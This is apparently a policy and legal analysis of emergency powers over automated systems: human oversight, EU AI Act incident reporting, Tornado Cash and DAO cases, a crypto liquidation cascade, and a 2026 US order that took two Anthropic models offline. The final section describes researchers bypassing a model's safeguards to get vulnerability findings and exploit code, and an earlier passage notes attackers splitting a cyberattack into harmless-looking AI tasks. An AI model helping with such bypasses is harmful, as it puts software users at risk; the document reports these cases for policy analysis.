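Involved interaction suits decisions such as a prison sentence or a large loan, where a delay of several minutes does little harm. Monitoring can work while a system runs at full speed if the harm develops slowly or is easy to reverse. The recruitment company could recall 3,000 rejection letters, but Uber could not undo a collision. None of these arrangements lets a person check every decision of a machine that acts in milliseconds, but people can still set limits on what it may do, as Citigroup's New York desk did when it capped the size of a trade.

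More human involvement also makes it harder to assign blame. If a person has answered 40 questions during a decision, a court may be unable to tell which answer led to the harm. If the person only gives a single approval at the end, their part is clear, but it is harder to see how the system reached its result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. Good logs would ease it, since an expert could rerun the decision with one answer changed, though this works only if the system always gives the same output for the same input.

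### Oversight as a way to hold someone to account

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this evidence and still want a person in charge. Someone who loses a job or a loan can ask that person for reasons, supply facts that the system missed and demand a new decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it permits them under a contract or with consent, the person affected has a right to human intervention and can contest the outcome. The review takes place after the decision, so the reviewer does not have to react at machine speed.

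This defence works only if the reviewer has real authority. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign off on the score.

Naming a person also makes it easy to blame them for faults they could not have caught. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge", a harsher version of Elish's moral crumple zone. A social worker may face blame for ignoring the data if they override a risk score before a tragedy, or for discrimination if they follow a biased score. Chiodo and colleagues use the Tempe crash to make the same point. They go too far in writing that the law did not hold Uber accountable in any form, since the company settled with the victim's family.

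Htin proposes using negligence law to put more of the burden on companies. Under the Learned Hand formula, a traditional test, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a hospital could spend $200,000 redesigning its diagnostic screens and remove a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, the expected saving would be $500,000, so leaving the screens as they are would be negligent. Precautions might include making a judge write down a provisional view before seeing a risk score, or training staff on examples in which the AI fails.

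The formula is less helpful when nobody can check the machine's output. If an AI finds tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, a doctor who spends longer on the scan still will not find the AI's mistakes. Catching them then has to depend mostly on the developer's testing, and a doctor's signature adds little.

Regulators also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight is effective, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. As the doctors' trial suggests, a company could plant known errors in the system's output, then record what share its overseers catch and how long they take. Such a test would show whether anyone presses the stop button in time, while a checklist would only confirm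 that the button exists. It would also supply the evidence that Green wants before an agency starts using the system.

### Incident reports and orders from national authorities

Authorities need to know when oversight fails, so Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, breaches of fundamental rights and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The reporting deadlines, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, run from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

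| Incident | Report due within | Report and response together |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure disruption, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Up to 9 days |
| Death | 10 days | Up to 17 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | Up to 22 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The developer must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the reporting duty passes to the deployer if the deployer discovers the incident and the developer does not answer within 24 hours. For comparison, California took 22 days to suspend Cruise.

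Article 73 also protects evidence. While investigating an incident, the developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This requirement could delay a repair, but it does not stop anyone from switching the system off.

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, there may be few incidents, if any, that a developer clearly has to report under Article 73.

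National authorities can also act without waiting for a report. Article 79 of the Act requires an authority to evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other product law requires it. If the company does not comply adequately, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

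Other governments and the Commission then have three months to object to the ban, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright prohibitions. One of these, the prohibition on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, applies from December 2, 2026 under the 2026 amendments. The government's ban applies during the review, so the review does not delay stopping the system. Delay is more likely to come from the evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline.

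EU product law has an emergency power similar to the American one. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. An authority could therefore set a deadline of hours under Article 79 if it already had the evidence, though the Act does not require this.

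However, national authorities are no longer in charge of supervising many well-known AI products. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. A chatbot from a company that trains its own models would usually fall into this group. A national authority that suspects a breach must ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Central control avoids 27 separate investigations, but a national authority that sees harm in its own country may have to wait for the AI Office to act.

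### The Commission's powers over models and platforms

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks, separately from the products built on them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its strongest power is to request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The article sets no deadline for the Commission or the developer.

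Before making the request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises it makes to reduce the risk legally binding. This resembles how the EU settles competition cases. The process suits disputes over testing or documentation, but it is poorly suited to an emergency in which a model is already causing damage.

A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, while the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. Because the fine comes after the refusal, it can speed up compliance only if the company believes the Commission will impose it.

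Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough staff, citing a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives an idea of how quickly the AI Act is likely to be enforced. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, and fined it €120 million two years later.

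The Commission's draft procedural rules offered a faster route. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that in urgent cases the Commission could order interim measures before formally opening a case, and could keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding. The final rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 93 does not mention interim orders, so a developer that received one could argue that the Commission had gone beyond the Act. A court would then have to decide the limits of the power during the emergency.

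Article 36 of the Digital Services Act is a crisis mechanism for extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in a large part of the EU. On a recommendation from a board of national regulators, the Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take steps against it. The requirement lasts for up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The platform chooses the specific measures, so the Commission cannot use Article 36 to order it to switch off a particular algorithm.

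The Commission does not appear to have used this mechanism. When violent and false posts spread after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, it sent formal requests for information to X, Meta and TikTok instead. Caution is justified because an emergency power over what people read is open to abuse. But the Commission must obtain a recommendation, adopt a decision and wait for the platform to choose a response, so Article 36 would help only in a crisis lasting days or weeks.

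### When several systems cause one incident

Reporting under Article 73 starts when a developer links its own system to some harm. In a cascade of interacting systems, each developer may honestly conclude that its system worked as designed. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) raised this objection to the Commission's draft guidance on the article in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They argued that the draft assumes a single system and a single event, and they pointed to the 2010 flash crash and to pricing programs at German fuel stations that pushed up prices by reacting to each other.

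The objection applies more to the draft guidance than to the Act. Article 73 covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", and a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough. The system does not have to be the only cause. Two of the examples, share trading and fuel pricing, are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so nobody would have to report such incidents under Article 73 however the Commission worded its guidance.

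The difficulty arises for systems on the list, as a hypothetical case shows. Three AI systems from different developers help to manage electricity supply. A false price signal makes each of them switch on 300 megawatts of demand at once. The local grid can absorb a sudden rise of 500 megawatts, so the total of 900 causes a blackout. Without any one of the systems, the rise would still have been 600 megawatts. Under the usual test for factual causation, each developer can therefore truthfully say that the blackout would have happened without its system.

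The Commission could cover this case with one sentence telling developers to report any incident their system contributed to, even if others did too. Harm that builds up from many small events is harder to cover. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite a cyberattack in which the attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for an AI model, so no single task would have seemed worth reporting. They also want a confidential way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report, which would help because outsiders may notice a pattern that no developer can see in its own records.

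The Commission published the draft for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), after the Act's August 2 deadline for issuing guidance. Almost a year after that deadline, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that the final version had not appeared, so the criticism had produced no published change by then. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately pass every serious incident on to the Commission. The Commission could therefore notice that three reports describe the same blackout, but only if each of the three developers believes it has something to report.

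## Blockchain programs that no one can switch off

An order to withdraw an AI system works only if some company can carry it out. No company can stop some blockchain programs, because their authors deliberately gave up the power to change them or shut them down. Shutdown orders have a similar limit with downloadable AI models, since nobody can recall the copies. The US government has tried sanctions against one blockchain program and criminal charges against its authors. Regulators and investors have also sued the people who run other such programs.

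### How Tornado Cash works

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs when someone sends it money or an instruction. For example, it might transfer a digital ticket to anyone who pays a set price. Thousands of computers hold copies of the blockchain, so police cannot stop the program by seizing a server. Its developers may keep the power to alter it, usually with a secret key. If they give up that power, the smart contract becomes immutable and nobody can reclaim control, as the appeals judge Don Willett explained in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024).

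Tornado Cash, which its developers put on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019, hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who learns who owns an address can follow that person's spending. A Tornado Cash user pays a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of identical deposits and receives a secret code. The user can later use the code to withdraw the same sum to a new address. If 50 people have money in the pool, an observer cannot tell which of them made a given withdrawal.

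One user, Tyler Almeida, donated to Ukraine's war effort this way because he feared that Russian hackers would trace an open payment to him. North Korean hackers used the same pools to launder stolen money. By then the developers could not shut the hackers out, because they had made the pools immutable in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

Stopping such a program is difficult but not impossible. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and the network picks one participant, called a validator, to propose each one. If 90% of validators refused to include Tornado Cash transactions but still accepted other validators' blocks, a user would wait ten blocks on average, or two minutes. If 99% refused, the average wait would be 20 minutes. The people who run the network could also agree to install new software that disables a smart contract. In 2016 most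 of them agreed to a change that undid a large theft from an investment fund on Ethereum, but the change took about a month.

### Why sanctions law did not cover the pools

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the pools. According to DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions*, OFAC said the program had handled $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. OFAC used an emergency power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The ban took effect at once, and anyone affected could challenge it afterwards.

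Six users, including Almeida, sued. The 1977 law lets the President block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the case depended on whether the pools were property. A district judge in Texas ruled that they were. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that ruling.

Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally keep others out, which nobody can do with the pools. OFAC's regulations also list contracts and services as property, and the government argued that the pools were both. The district judge had agreed that they were contracts, comparing them to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that an immutable pool, unlike a vending machine, has no owner who can unplug it and nobody on the other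 side to make an agreement. He also reasoned that the pools were not a service, because a service involves human effort and they were only a tool.

The judges acknowledged that their ruling left some dangerous technology outside the sanctions law, and said Congress would have to fix that. The ruling did not protect smart contracts that someone can still change. It also left open whether Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could sanction.

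Congress could amend the definition of property, but that would not give anyone a way to stop the pools. While the sanctions were in force, North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money, and law-abiding Americans needed a license from OFAC to retrieve theirs. The better practical argument for sanctions is that they drive away the honest users among whom criminals hide. If 45 of 50 depositors leave, an observer's chance of guessing which deposit belongs to a hacker rises from one in 50 to one in five.

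### What the government did next

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, cited a review of "novel legal and policy issues" and did not concede that the sanctions had been unlawful. The government then told the district judge that there was nothing left to decide, but the users objected that it could reimpose the sanctions. On April 28 the judge held that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

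The pools ran throughout the 31 months of sanctions and are still running. In November 2026, Barrington reported in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (2026) that the thief had begun moving tens of millions of dollars through the program after two months of silence.

Immutability can also harm the people who use the program. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, warned that today's computers could break a type of cryptography on which Tornado Cash relies. The foundation urged users to withdraw their money but said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe, according to Abrams's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026). CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reported that the pools held about $444 million. A bank could freeze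 accounts while it fixed such a flaw, but Tornado Cash depositors must withdraw their own money, and nobody can rescue the funds of those who miss the warning.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors have had more success against the developers than OFAC had against the program. Dutch authorities arrested the developer Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and a Dutch court later convicted him of money laundering. US prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. DL News reported in April 2025 that Pertsev was appealing and that Semenov was still at large.

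The US government alleges that Storm knowingly helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him on August 6, 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors want to retry him on both. The judge has set the retrial for April 26, 2027, while she considers his request for an acquittal, The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports.

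The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not settle Storm's case, because a conspiracy charge depends on what he knew and agreed to do, regardless of who owns the pools. The developers also kept working on Tornado Cash after giving up control of the pools, and created a registry of relayers, intermediaries who pay a user's transaction fee so that the fee does not reveal the user's identity. Even if the second jury convicts Storm on every count, he cannot switch off the pools, so the prosecution can only discourage others from building something similar.

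The sanctions ruling may encourage programs that no one can switch off, because a developer may be able to protect a smart contract from sanctions by destroying the key to it. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that this incentive conflicts with legislation requiring some organizations to keep their smart contracts upgradable. A legislature could go further and require a pause function before launch. But a key may give its holder more than the power to pause. On the trading platform in the next case, the same keys also controlled customers' money, so a thief who obtained them could have stolen it.

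### Ooki DAO: suing the people who voted

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by online vote, usually with one vote per digital token, and carries them out through smart contracts. Ooki DAO ran a platform for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company bZeroX had operated the platform until August 2021, when it handed control to the DAO. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform outside the regulator's authority.

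The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022 for running an unregistered exchange. Because the DAO had no office, the agency delivered the court papers through a help chat box and an online forum, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. The agency argued that token holders who voted had joined an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that a court can treat as a single defendant.

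Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge accepted the CFTC's theory and imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) also bans further violations and requires the removal of the DAO's website. The judge thought removing the site "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect". Its removal would cut off most customers, but not those who know how to send instructions directly to the smart contracts.

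Ooki was an easier target than Tornado Cash because its token holders could vote to pause trading, and so could obey a shutdown order. The case is a weak precedent. No defendant appeared, so the judge had to take the CFTC's factual allegations as true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* noted that the judgment did not make any individual pay, and Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* found it unclear who would count as a member for liability purposes.

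Voting is also a poor measure of control. Someone who holds $20 of tokens and votes once, against a dangerous change, has joined the association, while someone who holds $20 million and never votes has not, even though they could have decided the result. If token holders protect themselves by no longer voting, an emergency pause also becomes harder to approve.

### Lido DAO: investors as partners

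*Samuels v. Lido DAO* put much larger investors at risk. Lido pools customers' ether and uses it to help validate Ethereum transactions, which earns rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss, according to Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*. He sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were securities Lido should have registered. A company that appeared on Lido's behalf argued that the DAO was "just autonomous software that runs without human management", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025).

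In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the claims against Lido and three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. If a DAO owes $10 million and has $2 million in its treasury, a partner with 1% of the tokens could have to pay the remaining $8 million and then try to recover most of it from the other partners, some of whom may be anonymous.

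Miles Jennings, the top lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, objected that under this ruling even posting in a DAO's forum could make someone liable for other members' actions, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. The worry is reasonable for small token holders, who cannot control the business or inspect its code, and few of whom would expect to risk their savings. The counterargument is that the investors chose this structure and hoped to profit from it. Judge Chhabria was concerned that people might use novel legal arrangements to make money while escaping responsibility, Coinspeaker's *US Court Declares Lido DAO Members Legally Accountable* reported.

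The reply is convincing for the three firms, but much less so for someone who posts in a forum. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) stresses that the judge relied on allegations that the investors had "meaningfully participated" in running Lido. The judge also dismissed the fourth firm because Samuels had alleged too little against it. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether anyone owed Samuels money. A DAO can also limit its members' liability by registering as a company, which gives courts and regulators a named party to deal with.

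### The forced sales of October 10, 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges also rely on automatic rules that can do harm while working as designed. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date, and these customers put up only a fraction of the bet as collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives the example of a trader whose $1,000 of collateral disappears if the price falls by about 10%. To avoid a loss of its own, the exchange sells the position at the market price before that happens. The sale pushes the price down further, which can leave other traders short of collateral.

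In a simplified market, each $1 million of forced sales lowers the price by one percentage point. One group of traders runs short of collateral when the price has fallen by 5%, a second at 8% and a third at 12%.

| Event | Forced sales | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news arrives | None | 5% |
| First group runs short | $3 million | 8% |
| Second group runs short | $4 million | 12% |
| Third group runs short | $5 million | 17% |

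If the news had lowered the price by only 4%, there would have been no forced sales at all.

On October 10, 2025, a wave of forced liquidations followed bad news about tariffs. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the onset to 20:50 UTC, late on a Friday afternoon in New York. The commonly reported total of positions closed by force across all exchanges is about $19 billion. On Hyperliquid, one of these exchanges, prices fell so fast that many traders' losses exceeded their collateral. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) puts the resulting shortfall at $304.5 million in 12 minutes.

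Hyperliquid covered the shortfall by auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions against those of the losers. This can break the cascade because it adds no new sales to the market, but traders who bet correctly and had enough collateral lose part of their gains and any protection the positions gave them. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, and examines a burst of these closures between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC.

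Each exchange could have stopped trading on its own platform, but the exchanges share no circuit breaker, and no authority could have halted them all. The SEC's emergency power covers securities but not Bitcoin futures, and the CFTC's covers exchanges registered with it but not the large offshore ones. Even an official with the necessary power would have had only 26 minutes to act between the onset and Hyperliquid's burst of forced closures. Halting a single exchange could also have trapped its customers in losing positions while prices kept falling elsewhere.

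Officials also could not easily have reversed the damage afterwards. In 2010 the stock exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades that evening, but cryptocurrency traders can move their winnings out of reach within minutes. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) concludes that exchanges of this kind often have to use automatic rules to cover shortfalls during the crash. The paper reconstructs what Hyperliquid did from the exchange's public records, but Binance, a larger exchange run by a company, does not publish enough data to check each forced closure.

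*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* argues that the danger was visible beforehand, because too few buy orders were waiting to absorb large forced sales. An exchange could have traders put up more collateral. A trader who puts up $2,000 for a $10,000 position can survive a price fall of nearly 20%, about twice as much as one who puts up $1,000. But an exchange that asks for more collateral than its rivals may lose customers to them, along with the fees it earns on those customers' trades.

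## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

A company that runs an AI model on servers it controls can withdraw the model from every user within hours, unlike Tornado Cash, which nobody can switch off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, and that evening Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. It was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

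### From release to shutdown

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were two versions of one model. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards to block dangerous requests.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
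| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
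| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. An official said the government then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

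The 90-minute deadline is less certain than the rest of the timeline. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reported it, but again from an unnamed source familiar with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact minute the letter arrived and mentions no earlier deadline. If the caller set one, it expired almost three hours before the letter arrived.

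Anthropic carried out the order in less than five hours. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, and officials and the company spent much of that time in talks. The Commerce Department could move faster than California had against Cruise, partly because its evidence came from Amazon rather than from the company under investigation. Anthropic said it had heard of no harm from the bypass, so it is unclear when to start measuring the time to stop.

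The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, but still allowed Americans to use them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone.

### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of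 line" with them.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a much more alarming account. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that Sacks also alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it.

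The two accounts are partly about different things. Anthropic's tests showed that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but officials had to guess what else a skilled attacker with more time might get from the same method. Anthropic maintains that the method was narrow and unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but it had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion. The government published no assessment of its own, so outsiders could not compare the two.

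Anthropic later trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use an "is-informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, whereas companies usually learn of new export controls from published rules, often after a chance to comment on a draft. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A chip company that receives one may lose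 a few customers, but Anthropic's letter covered every foreign person in the world.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

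- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, in a story carried as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- The Export Administration Regulations let BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

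The second ground fits the letter badly. If a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa asked Fable 5 to find a mistake in a shopping website, Anthropic would have needed a federal license under the letter to answer, although Canada is an ally and the request has nothing to do with spying. The letter also did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone out without an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. By contrast, ordinary license applications also go to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,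 another part of the Commerce Department.

Lifting the order involved more agencies than imposing it. In late June, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return after others had cleared it, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). This is awkward for an emergency power, because a single department can quickly make a mistake that the company then needs several departments to agree to correct.

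### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law covers information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Whether the order was lawful therefore depended heavily on what Anthropic releases when a model answers a customer's question.

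The clearest candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

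The models' answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a fix for a shopping website would not. If the government relied on this theory, it would have to explain why it banned every answer when only a few were dangerous. It could argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, but the legal question would then depend on the disputed weakness.

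The Commerce Department's letter applied to access itself, which is the hardest position to defend. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on that advice, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the agency lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws only to settle a doubt.

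Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a better argument for the government, based on distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this. If a customer can extract much of a model's ability through ordinary use, access resembles a release. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and computers convert into object code that people can barely read. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. BIS has also said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

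The analogy is fair, though distillation may be more practical than reconstructing source code. More importantly, distillation does not explain why the department lifted the controls after Anthropic improved a filter against hacking requests and promised to cooperate on security. Such a filter does little to stop a competitor from collecting answers on other subjects.

### What a court could have done

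The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so even a strong argument about the meaning of "release" might have failed.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. It had recently filed for a share offering, which gave it a reason to want a quick settlement. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion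 claimed a contractual right to use the model.

The government withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Tornado Cash users, by contrast, continued their lawsuit after the Treasury lifted its sanctions and won a ruling that the sanctions were unlawful. Because no court made a similar ruling in Legion's case, the Commerce Department can use the same legal theory again.

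The Commerce Department has also kept the option of restricting the models again. The June 26 letter let listed organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In return for the full withdrawal of the license requirement on June 30, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

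### Whether the order was justified

The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. If strangers could turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool, a rule that took months to write would have come too late, and officials say they had already tried persuasion. Blocking users in hostile countries would have added nothing, since Anthropic already did that, and a spy can disguise their location or work through a company elsewhere. A worldwide ban on foreign users is harder to evade.

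Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with a faulty safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have complied with the order while leaving the bypass open to criminals in the United States. The shutdown removed that risk only because Anthropic could not check, and so cut off everyone. That included people who were using the models to find and repair vulnerabilities. Dawn reported that within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

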